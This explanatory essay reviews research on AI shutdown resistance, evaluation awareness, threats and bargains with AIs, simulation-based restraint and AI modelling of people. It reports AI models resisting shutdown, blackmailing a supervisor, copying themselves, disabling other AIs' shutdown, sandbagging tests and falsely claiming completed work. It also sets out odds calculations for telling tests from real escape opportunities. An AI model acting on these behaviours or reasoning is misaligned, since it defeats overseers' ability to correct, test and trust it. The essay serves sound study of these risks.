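Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

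In that version, nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. When Palisade told them to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when Palisade added that this instruction had priority over all others. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports about 90% resistance for Grok 4 under a strongly worded instruction. The two figures may come from different versions of the prompt, since Zhang, Li and colleagues note in *SurvAIval* (2026) that even the position of the instruction affected the results.

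Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, ran a similar test at Google DeepMind and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs at first, in 84% when it was warned to allow a shutdown, and in 100% when it was also told clearly that the shutdown mattered more than the maths. It still complied every time when they added that it would be wiped and replaced. With the same clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown.

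Gemini often seems to have treated the situation as a puzzle to solve. In 89% of the runs in which it failed to comply despite the warning, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers compares this to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game early might assume that the warning is part of the game.

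A reader objects that the instrumental argument expects an AI to resist shutdown precisely because it is trying to finish a task. Clear instructions can stop one unwanted behaviour, but nobody can list every such behaviour in advance. One of the researchers answers that the worst dangers become much easier to avoid if people can set a model's goals and limits in plain words. They disagree mainly about whether people will still be able to do so as developers train models on longer tasks.

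### Blackmail and self-copying

In 2025 Anthropic gave models access to a fictional company's emails, which revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it said it was a test.

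The aim of finishing a task can't easily explain all the blackmail. Most models still used blackmail when Anthropic ran a version in which they had no assigned goal and their replacement had the same priorities. Some reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad, while others didn't trust what the supervisor had said about the replacement.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame gaps in Anthropic's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats in which Claude had no tools. They think Claude took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs do in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about how Claude should behave, along with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut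 its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour worked better than only showing it the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on this kind of test, according to The Next Web (2026). But a zero can be misleading, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the test and still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

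The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience in 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it "really doesn't want to be shut down". But according to Quanta Magazine, the testers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs and said nothing else mattered. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that in a test of this kind, OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement about 2% of the time.

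### The results from 2026

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office and computing tasks. Each task had an official method and a shortcut that was usually against the rules, such as getting around a control that would shut down the agent's machine. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

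Making the official method impossible raised the rate of rule-breaking by 15.7 percentage points. Wording that implied the agent's own existence was at stake had almost no effect. This suggests that agents mostly broke the rules to get the job done.

Zhang and colleagues found much more resistance in a set of 142 scenarios. In each one, a simulated person lets an agent decide something about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown or hand its work to a replacement. Across 15 models, agents resisted in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents resisted most often when deciding whether to give up access or computing power (69% of those episodes).

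The two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues counted agents as resisting even if they protested and then obeyed, though in 70% of the cases counted, the person didn't get the outcome they needed. The researchers also deliberately put pressure on the agents, for example by making the shutdown permanent. Claude Haiku 5.5, which resisted in 61% of episodes, often just handed the decision back to the person, which might be reasonable.

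In a milder case at OpenAI, an internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a chat that an update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea, wrote handover notes and warned the researcher, according to 凤凰网's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026). OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams doesn't count this as misalignment but says that models preparing for shutdown could make other incidents worse.

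Experiments are still a weak guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that evidence exists but has serious limitations. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory.

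### A drive, a story or a task?

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate concern for the task from self-preservation by changing who would suffer the consequences of a decision. In one pair of scenarios, an agent labelled transcripts to train a lie detector. It mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor someone else. In another pair, an agent deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to its deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

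Other results suggest that agents resist out of concern for the work or for other people. A coding agent resisted uninstalling itself in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when its memory held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. Agents resisted budget cuts that would remove an ordinary tool at least as often as cuts that would remove the agent.

All three explanations seem to be partly right. The task explains Palisade's results well, and imitation of stories probably explains much of the blackmail, but neither easily explains why agents mislabel transcripts more often when the detector will monitor them. This mislabeling doesn't show that the agents feel anything, though. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argues in Quanta Magazine that an AI could care about surviving only if it had something like a body that it had to keep intact.

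The reason an AI resists shutdown makes little difference to a person it blackmails, but it matters more to someone who hopes to exploit the behaviour. If an agent resists only because its task would go unfinished, a promise that another agent will finish the task may be enough to make it accept a shutdown. An agent that imitates stories may instead respond as a fictional AI would, and fictional AIs rarely accept shutdown without a fight.

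### Threatening and tipping chatbots

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2025 that models tend to do better if you threaten them. A Wharton team that included Meincke tested this claim and the popular belief that offering a tip helps. Neither threats of violence nor tips of up to a trillion dollars affected overall performance, according to Ukranews' *ChatGPT is no longer afraid of your threats*. Unusual prompts like these improved answers to some questions by up to 36%, but the researchers warned that the effects were unpredictable, Search Engine Journal reports.

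The Wharton team measured how well models answered questions, and a threat can't give a model knowledge it lacks. Their results are therefore better evidence against the popular trick of adding threats or offers of money to prompts than against a survival drive. A chatbot also has little reason to believe a stranger who threatens it or offers it a trillion dollars.

### When a threat works

If the target simply weighs costs and benefits, a threat succeeds only if

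p × L > C

Here p is the target's estimate of the probability that you will carry out the threat if it refuses, L is what it would then lose, and C is what it would lose by complying. Suppose an agent values staying on at 100 points and would lose 20 points by complying. It should comply only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that you will switch it off for refusing.

This assumes that complying makes the agent safe. If the agent thinks there is a chance q that you will switch it off even if it complies, the condition becomes (p − q) × L > C. With p at 50% and q at 40%, complying saves it only 10 points on average but gives up 20, so it refuses. A more frightening threat doesn't help if it also makes the agent trust you less.

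A threat can also give the agent a reason to resist. Suppose it could try to escape your control, with a 10% chance of success, and you would certainly switch it off if it failed. An agent that expects to stay on would risk 100 points and gain nothing by trying. But if it believes there is a 95% chance that you will switch it off even if it doesn't try to escape, waiting is worth 5 points on average and trying to escape is worth 10.

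Some experimental evidence supports this. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of episodes in which agents resisted and the person didn't get what they needed fell from 24% to 12%. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, so the effect depends on the model. *Some AI models will hurt you to make their pain go away* (McRae, 2026) describes a test of whether AI models respond to something like pain, in which a handful chose actions that harmed the user if this would make it stop.

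The same formula applies to threats against people. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the supervisor only had to cancel a shutdown to stop the threat, while exposure could end a marriage or lead to the loss of a job. People have reputations and families to lose, so an AI might be able to threaten them more easily than they could threaten it.

### Bargains need promises

People could also offer an AI something it wants in return for cooperation. If the AI values the reward at B, expects to lose C by cooperating, and thinks there is a probability t that people will keep their word, it should accept only if t × B > C. But it may have to give up its advantage before it gets the reward. For example, once an AI has revealed a hidden copy of itself, people have less reason to keep their promise, and it can't take them to court. A model that knows researchers often invent scenarios to test it also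 has reason to doubt that the offer is real.

Anthropic has made one such promise in its constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how the model should behave. The company commits to try to preserve the numbers that make up its models, even retired ones. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Anthropic also says it will look for ways to do this if the company closes. If Claude believes the promise, it has less to lose from a shutdown and so less reason to resist one, but people also can't get much from it by threatening to delete it.

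People would also have to trust the AI. In 35% of the cases of resistance Zhang and colleagues found, the agent promised to do what the person needed and never did it. In another 9%, it falsely claimed to have done it already. A bargain with such an agent would be worth little unless people could check what it had done.

### Copies and successors

Unlike a frightened animal, which has only one body and can't easily choose not to be afraid, an AI may have many copies. If 1,000 copies share a goal worth 100 points and contribute equally to it, deleting one would remove only 0.1 points, so it wouldn't be worth giving up 20 points to save that copy. Giving in would also teach people that threats work. For a threat to be effective, people would have to threaten all the copies, and they might not know where they all are.

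If an AI cares only about its task, it might not mind being deleted as long as a successor carries on. People could still threaten the task, for example by breaking the coffee machine instead of the robot. And if an AI fully accepts shutdown, as Russell would like, people have less need to threaten it.

Copies may protect each other, though. In experiments led by Dawn Song at Berkeley, seven models were given tasks that would lead to another AI's shutdown if done faithfully. All seven sometimes protected the other AI, Kahn reports. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when another AI was present, and in 1% when it was alone. Song doesn't know why, and the models may have been playing a role. But if more advanced agents behave the same way, someone who threatens one of them may face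 resistance from the others.

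## Can people deceive an AI about its own situation?

Threats and promises work only on an AI that believes them, and people have an unusual amount of control over what an AI believes. They write its instructions and can invent the company it seems to work for and every email in its inbox. If the story doesn't convince the AI, they can revise it and start a new conversation. This may be people's strongest advantage, because it doesn't require them to be smarter than the AI. Developers already use invented situations to test their models, but the models are getting better at detecting them.

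### Invented scenarios

Developers want to know whether an agent would lie or do damage if it had a good opportunity, but they don't want to give it a real one, so they make one up. In one exercise, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, asks an agent to fix software that can't be fixed and checks whether it claims to have succeeded. In another exercise, an agent has to record measurements that exceed the permitted limit, and it can avoid a penalty by logging false numbers.

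These tests predict real behaviour only if the agent believes the scenario, or would act the same way without believing it. A person who notices a hidden camera might hand in a lost wallet they would otherwise keep. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The forum writer cheema (2026) calls this evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Claude Opus 4 didn't behave this way in the blackmail scenario, and made threats far more often when it said the situation was real.

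If a model realizes that a scenario is a test, the result may be worthless. In October 2025 Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to show what the model would do in a real emergency, as the company explains in a passage quoted by Willison. Apollo had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6 and couldn't meaningfully assess its alignment, according to Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness*.

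### How often models notice

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure the awareness a model states, by having a second model read the first one's written reasoning and flag any statement that the situation looks like a test.

At several points while training o3 to be more capable, OpenAI measured how often o3's output mentioned that it was being tested. On tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tests. The rate stayed at zero on tests of ability, so o3 hadn't simply started calling everything a test. OpenAI also says that models appear to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable, citing a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues as part of its evidence.

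Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). The figures come from Neo Research, an independent laboratory in Singapore. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on Neo Research's measure, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

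A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. To look for this unspoken awareness, researchers examine the activity inside the model for patterns that seem to represent being tested. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The summary *Evaluation Awareness* says that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic also classified each of the model's turns:

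| Sign of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Unspoken only | 6.5% |
| Spoken only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Only about 4% of the turns with clear internal signs also included a written one, so anyone reading only the model's reasoning would have missed nearly all of them.

Newer Claude models seem to be more aware of being tested. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its internal activity. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a second model used the internal evidence to score each test transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of the test seemed to have shaped something the tested model did. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for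 Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% reported for Mythos Preview came from a different measure, so it isn't comparable.

### Why both measures are uncertain

A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gave six open models prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and collected 3,000 answers from each. Each model said nothing about being tested in at least 93.9% of its answers. That could mean the prompts were convincing, but Mythos Preview shows how little awareness can be detected from what a model says.

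The same doubt applies when the rate falls. In the exercise with the false log, o3 reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9% of runs late in its capability training and in 2.7% by the time OpenAI released it. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model learned to do the right thing for the right reasons or stopped writing about how testers might judge it.

Even when a model mentions a test, it can be hard to tell what it believes. OpenAI's models used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, sometimes switching between them within one piece of reasoning. They also often mentioned "Redwood", apparently a reference to Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In five of the exercises, the model used that name more often than "OpenAI" and seemed to apply it to almost anything connected with testing.

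Measures of unspoken awareness are hard to check because researchers need examples where they already know whether the model recognised the test. They can't get these by asking the model, since the question changes what it is reading, and knowing that a prompt came from a test doesn't show whether the model noticed. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a marker in its final answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Other researchers can now check whether measures taken from inside the model agree with the marker. But a habit trained into one model may not look the same internally as awareness that arose by itself in another.

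*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that checking either kind of measure also requires data from real use. This is somewhat circular, since developers run the tests to find out what a model will do before they release it.

### Does suspicion change what models do?

A model's ability to recognise tests is a problem mainly if it behaves differently in real use. Anthropic tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by turning down patterns of internal activity linked to things such as fake or suspicious content. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says the model then mentioned being tested much less and misbehaved more. At least some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on suspecting a test, although adjusting a model's internals can have other effects too.

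A small outside experiment suggests that Claude Fable 5.2 is especially sensitive to being told it is in a test. It tested whether the model would take a tempting but forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7%, but made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) calls the results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, so it hadn't become honest in general.

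Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use, although researchers mostly worry about the opposite. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what a test was for. For example, an agent that thinks the testers want persistence might continue despite a warning that it would otherwise have heeded.

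Hsu and Arnesen then told the agents only that the test was an evaluation, which made no significant difference. Telling them its correct purpose improved their results substantially, and telling them a false purpose made the results substantially worse. This may not conflict with peralice's finding, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also hinted at what the benchmark was measuring.

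The size of the effect in the strongest models is still unclear. Anthropic saw only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour, and cheema complains that the company doesn't report how large the effect is for Mythos 5.2 or whether it makes the model behave better or worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as one limit on what the model's good alignment results can show.

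### The odds that it's a test

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief, and it shows why a convincing test is hard to write. In the rule's simplest form, you multiply your starting odds between two explanations by how many times more likely the evidence is under one than under the other.

Suppose a model initially treats a test and real use as equally likely, so the odds of a test are 1 to 1. It then reads the emails from the blackmail scenario, which reveal both an affair and a planned shutdown. If a coincidence like that is eight times as common in tests as in real use, the odds of a test rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise the odds to 64 to 1 and the probability to over 98%. A tester therefore has to get every detail right, because the model can infer that it is probably in a test from only one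 or two wrong details.

An AI can sometimes tell from the question itself that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers.

Developers can respond by making tests look more like real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has the new model take them up from there. Ordinary conversations rarely contain a chance to do something terrible, though, so this method is better at predicting everyday faults. Another proposal is to give models less to go on. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much*, suggests removing descriptions of specific tests from the text that potentially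 dangerous models learn from. (GPT-6 Astra wrote the first draft of the proposal.)

Testers don't need to convince the model that every test is real. Igor Ivanov, who designs such tests, argues that it's acceptable for a model to suspect a test all the time, as long as it can't tell tests from real use. By Bayes' rule, a cue that is equally common in both doesn't change the odds that the model is being tested. Models sometimes suspect a test when there isn't one. A commenter on *Predicting LLM safety before release* says this happens when a tool throws an error or a file changes unexpectedly. But it seems to be rare in ordinary use. In one sample, OpenAI found reasoning about grading or oversight in only about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

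The odds are different for the situations that matter most. Suppose an agent finds an unguarded way to copy itself out of the laboratory, and developers have staged 999 such opportunities for every one that arose by accident. Before the agent looks at any details, the odds that it is in a test are 999 to 1. If it then finds a cue that is 100 times as common in real life as in tests, the odds fall to about 10 to 1, which is still a 91% chance of a test. It would need evidence 999 times as common in real life as in tests to reach even odds.

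A very capable system in a closed environment might stay unsure whether its situation was real for as long as people wanted, because intelligence can't find evidence that isn't there. With internet access it could do much better, because it would be hard to fake thousands of web pages by different people that all agree about last week's weather and football results. If the system started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against its situation being real, three independent cues, each ten times as common in real situations as in fake ones, would bring it to even odds. People's advantage also depends on real opportunities staying rare, so every security lapse weakens it a little.

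### Making an AI suspect a simulation

Some people hope to use this uncertainty to restrain an advanced system as well as to test it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this idea anthropic capture. An AI that thinks it might be in a simulation has a reason to behave in whatever way its simulators would reward. Nobody has to build the simulation, because the possibility alone could be enough. Bostrom suggests that a rule backed only by an imaginary simulator might restrain an AI better than physical confinement.

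Alexey Turchin, a Russian transhumanist, has written an open letter to a future AI, partly to make it doubt that its world is real. proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI* quotes him asking how the AI can be certain that it isn't in a "multilevel simulation" run by humans to measure its benevolence. Escaping from one level wouldn't prove that it had reached the real world. Turchin also gives the AI reasons to cooperate and includes "philosophical landmines", problems so hard that he hopes they would stop it for ever. He puts the chance of turning a hostile and very powerful AI friendly at 1%.

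An AI's suspicion that it is in a simulation is more likely to restrain it if it gives up little by behaving well. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 points to the AI, attempting one in a simulation gets it deleted for 0 points, and behaving well is worth 90 points either way. If q is the probability it gives to being in a simulation, attempting a takeover has an expected value of (1 − q) × 100 points, so behaving well is the better choice whenever q is above 10%. If behaving well is worth only 1 point, q has to be above 99%. The idea therefore works best on AIs that can get most of what they want without a takeover, which were already less dangerous.

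Stephen Holler, a physicist at Fordham University, doubts that Turchin's arguments would stop an AI, because it would presumably want to keep growing whatever anyone told it. He also thinks a simulation could make things worse, because an AI would have no compelling reason to spare people who are only code.

The AI would also have to guess what its simulators want. Turchin hopes it would conclude that they are testing its kindness, but they might equally be testing its efficiency or studying how civilisations end. Models already make mistakes like this in much simpler tests. OpenAI notes that a model can recognise a test of alignment and still wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, even dangerous ones.

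Recent accidents lend some support to Holler's second worry. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were simulated, though what the model believed is unclear.

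These models were doing a hacking exercise, so the cases offer little evidence about whether fear of a simulator would restrain an AI that was plotting a takeover. But they do suggest that teaching an AI "this may not be real" is risky. The AI might conclude that it should behave in case somebody is watching, or that it needn't care about the victims, and people can't easily control which conclusion it draws.

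### The price of lying to AI systems

Each invented scenario also gives AI systems a reason to distrust people. Even a model that never recognizes such a scenario as fake could learn about the practice from published accounts of safety tests.

An AI's distrust becomes a problem when people want to make it an honest offer, such as a reward for a misaligned AI that reveals its goals. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* points out that people routinely lie to AI systems in tests, so an AI might doubt both the offer and its whole view of the situation. If it thinks only one such offer in 100 is genuine, the reward would have to be worth more than 100 times what it gives up by accepting.

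More realistic tests make this worse. If developers make invented offers look exactly like real ones, an AI won't be able to tell when an offer is real. The same goes for emergencies, and in a real one people might badly need the AI to believe them.

In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden argues that developers should be more honest with AI systems, but he doesn't want them to give up invented scenarios entirely, because they learn too much from them. He proposes that AI companies adopt a policy stating when they intend to be honest with their models. In particular, he argues that companies shouldn't deceive AI systems about the kinds of things they may later want to make honest deals about.

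A developer that can invent a whole company can also invent an honesty policy, so the AI needs some reason to believe that the policy is real and that the developer follows it. A public record of kept promises would help, particularly if outsiders had checked it and written about it for years, because that would be much harder to fake than a single message. Such a record takes time to build, so developers would have to start keeping promises to today's models, long before they need an advanced system to believe them.

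## How well can an AI model the person it is dealing with?

People can rehearse a deception on an AI by restarting it from the same point. An AI trying to manipulate someone can't do this with a person, so it has to rely on a model of how people think. It could infer a person's traits from their writing, predict how people in general respond, or track what one person knows and wants during a conversation. AI systems already predict average responses well but are less reliable about individuals. In one careful test of tracking another player's state of mind, a strong 2025 model did no better than chance, although it was still good at persuading people.

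### Guessing traits from text

People tell chatbots a lot about themselves. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in about a third of the 1.24 million messages. They then removed messages in which people openly stated details such as their age, gender or religion. They used Llama 3.3 70B, a freely downloadable model, to guess the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 users from the remaining messages.

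The scores below run from 0 to 1. A method scores higher when it finds more of the members of each group, and lower when it puts other people in that group.

| Trait | Always guessing the commonest answer | Conventional machine learning | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When Llama got the country or gender right, it typically needed only the first 5% of a person's history. Some cases were fairly easy, such as Brazilians who wrote in Portuguese. But it relied heavily on stereotypes. It mistook half of the women for men, often because they asked about technical subjects, and it often placed fluent English speakers from Pakistan in the United States or Britain. It didn't correctly identify any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Stronger models might do better, as Zaman and Garimella acknowledge.

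Personality is harder to infer. Psychologists usually measure five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers compare a model's guesses with people's own questionnaire answers using a correlation, r, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

How accurately AI models judge personality varies a lot with the text they are given. Guesses from Facebook activity correlated with self-reports at only 0.18 to 0.31 in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*. The correlations were higher, from 0.38 to 0.58, in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), where a chatbot could ask questions. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models people's video diaries or spontaneous thoughts.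 The models' scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as ratings by friends and family usually do. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind* opens by suggesting that AI may understand you better than your family does, but later says that the study didn't test AI against anyone's friends or family.

*Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for GPT-5 mini on 518 interviews, where its best correlation for any trait was 0.16. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 mini on four-fifths of the interviews and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, it reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but its predictions of openness were still useless. The interviews came from groups as different as firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis,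 so the model may partly have learned how the groups differ.

Even a respectable correlation leaves a lot of uncertainty about one person. Guesses that correlate at r with the truth can reduce the typical error to √(1 − r²) times what it would be if you assumed everyone was average. The error shrinks by about 5% at r = 0.3, 19% at 0.58 and 31% at 0.72. A manipulator who knows your conscientiousness score to within that margin still can't tell from it what you will do in a specific case, such as whether you will check an invoice.

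### Predicting people in general

Language models are better at predicting averages than individual responses. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments that measured effects such as how a message changes people's opinions. They had GPT-4 answer the questions as many different Americans. The effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

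*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that GPT-4 did about as well on unpublished studies that it couldn't have read. But its predictions were much weaker for field experiments. It was also much better at predicting which message would work better on Americans overall than at predicting how the effect would differ between groups, such as men and women.

The economist Eva Vivalt tested newer models on harder material in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). The models had no web access and worked from the published plans for economic studies, mostly randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 results from 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people differ on the outcome studied). Guessing the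 average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082.

Vivalt also compared average squared errors, which count big misses more heavily. Astra's was 0.021, against 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1, 0.035 for guessing the average effect and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Astra also gave wider ranges for the results that proved harder to predict. These comparisons are with an older model and simple rules, so they don't show that Astra beats a good economist.

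Training on human data can also make models better at predicting people. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. For studies outside its training data, its predictions matched the spread of people's answers 26% better than they had before the training. An AI company with millions of real conversations could presumably do something similar. A manipulator could use such a model to test many approaches on a simulated crowd before contacting anyone.

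### From the crowd to one person

A digital twin is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would, using what that person has said before. In early results described in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins that used interviews and surveys reproduced people's other survey answers 86% as consistently as the people themselves did when asked again. Another set, which used over 500 answers from each person, reached 88% on a similar measure.

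In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the 500-answer project back for 19 new studies and compared their answers with their digital twins' answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. A model given only 14 basic facts, such as age, income and political party, scored 0.746. One given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. On this measure, the hundreds of extra answers did not improve the score by more than chance could explain.

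The extra answers did help a little in telling people apart. When correlations were calculated across people for each question, the twins' answers correlated with the real ones at 0.20 on average, compared with 0.15 for the model that knew only basic facts. The earlier interview study reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across all of each person's answers. A model can do well on that measure by knowing what nearly everyone thinks. For example, it can guess that someone prefers holidays to dental appointments without knowing anything about them, but it needs to know about individuals to work out who dreads the dentist most.

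The twins also behaved more rationally than the people they copied, so they are a poor guide to how people act when they panic or want to please. This may be partly due to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites tests in which such training made models less like people. It also cites tests in which telling a chatbot whom to imitate didn't improve its predictions about individuals.

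### A game of telling people just enough

Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others do in terms of what they believe and want. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and doesn't see someone move it to a box, and a child has to predict where Sally will look for it. Language models often pass written versions, but small changes to the story can make them fail. A model could also pass by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

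*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the player has to use knowledge of somebody's mind to change their choice. A persuader wants a target to choose one of three proposals. In one scenario, each proposal affects the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts to know. The persuader knows all nine, and the target is missing four. At first the target prefers proposal C. If it learns only two particular facts, it will switch to A, which the persuader wants. If it learns everything, it will choose B, so a persuader who reveals all the facts loses.

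The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the revealed condition, but not in the hidden one. To succeed in the hidden condition, it has to find this out by asking the right questions, work out how each fact would affect the target's choice, and then disclose only the useful facts.

Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two ruin the plan and five make no difference. If a persuader discloses n facts at random, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is

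(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts then turn up among the other seven. The result peaks at only 7.5%, with six disclosures.

Moore and colleagues compared how well humans and o3 persuaded three kinds of target. The first was a program that answered questions honestly and accepted every fact it was given, but gave no information unless asked and ignored rhetoric. The second was people playing a role with assigned values, and the third was people following their own values.

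| Target | Persuader | Success, hidden | Success, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
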